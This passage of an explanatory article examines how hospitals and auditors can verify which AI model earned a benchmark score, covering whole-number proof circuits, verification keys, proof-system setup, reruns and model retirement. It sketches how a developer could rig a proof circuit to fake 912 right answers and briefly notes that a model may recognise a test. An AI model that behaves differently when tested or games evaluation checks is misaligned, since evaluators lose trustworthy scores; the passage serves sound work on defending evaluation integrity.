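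Both systems' proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, while ordinary services use rounded decimals. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the top choice of FlashProve's whole-number model at every token. An honest developer could therefore fail a challenge about an ordinary reply. The effect on a benchmark score may be much smaller, since Solberg found that the whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU. The certificate should still name the whole-number version, because the proof covers that version.

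Song's FlashProve-Next is meant to prove what the ordinary service ran by checking randomly chosen parts of the computation. Its default settings can accept a response in which just under half of the computation is wrong, and stricter settings require more computation. Song produced a full proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model in 450 seconds, so the method is much further from working on large models than FlashProve is.

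### Why the verification key can't come from the prover

Suppose the developer changes the circuit so that it outputs the right letter whenever it sees one of Calder's questions, whatever the model would have answered. The developer runs the setup, keeps the proving key and sends the hospital the verification key and a proof of 912 right answers. The proof passes because this circuit did give 912 right answers, but the circuit isn't Heron-2.

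The hospital, or an auditor it trusts, must therefore derive the verification key from the agreed circuit. Solberg applies the same rule to Sable, where the server must never supply the weight commitment or the digest that fixes the rest of the computation. For an open model, anyone can recompute both from the published files.

For a closed model, Calder's certificate is a good place to record a weight commitment and the digest of an agreed circuit. Calder would check the developer's 1,000 proofs against that one commitment and circuit, then sign the score together with the commitment and digest. The hospital already has Calder's public key, so it can check the signature. It can later ask the developer to prove an answer under the same commitment, and a proof from a different model would fail.

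The proof system used by South and colleagues also requires trust in its setup, which uses secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs, so many people contribute to them in a public ceremony, which is safe if at least one participant destroys their share. Sable and FlashProve rely on hash functions instead and don't need such a secret.

### Running the test again

An auditor can also repeat the test, which costs about as much as the first run and doesn't require trust in a hardware maker or a proof circuit. A rerun can expose an invented score or a lucky run, and an auditor who marks the answers with different software may find a scoring fault. If the hospital has Heron-2's weights and Calder will share the questions with the auditor, a rerun is probably better value than an enclave or a proof. A rerun doesn't help with memorised questions or a model that recognises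 the test, unless the auditor writes new questions.

The auditor also needs the original model, which the provider may have withdrawn. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) examined 22 model retirements at three providers. The median time from release to retirement was about 16 months, and 17 of the 22 lasted less than two years. Calder's one-year certificate might easily outlive a hosted model that was already several months old when Calder tested it.

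Testing the replacement model instead can give quite different results. Ku and Siddiqui compared models on 50 cases that each model had to approve or decline. One retiring model and the successor its host recommended gave different decisions on 19 cases. Another pair differed on 32, but the older model had approved 49 of the 50 cases, which makes it an unusual baseline. The comparisons used existing data, and the old and new models had run with different settings, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the replacement. Random variation explains little of the difference, because repeated runs of the same model almost always gave the same decision.

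The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep certain documents for ten years, but Ku and Siddiqui note that it doesn't require them to keep the model running. Calder could ask the developer to deposit a copy of the weights with a third party for as long as anyone may need to dispute the score.

Without a copy of the retired model, an auditor can still re-mark the logged answers but can't ask the model anything new. The auditor can also check an enclave report or a proof made during the original test, as long as the hospital has kept the root keys, approved code digests or verification key needed for the check.
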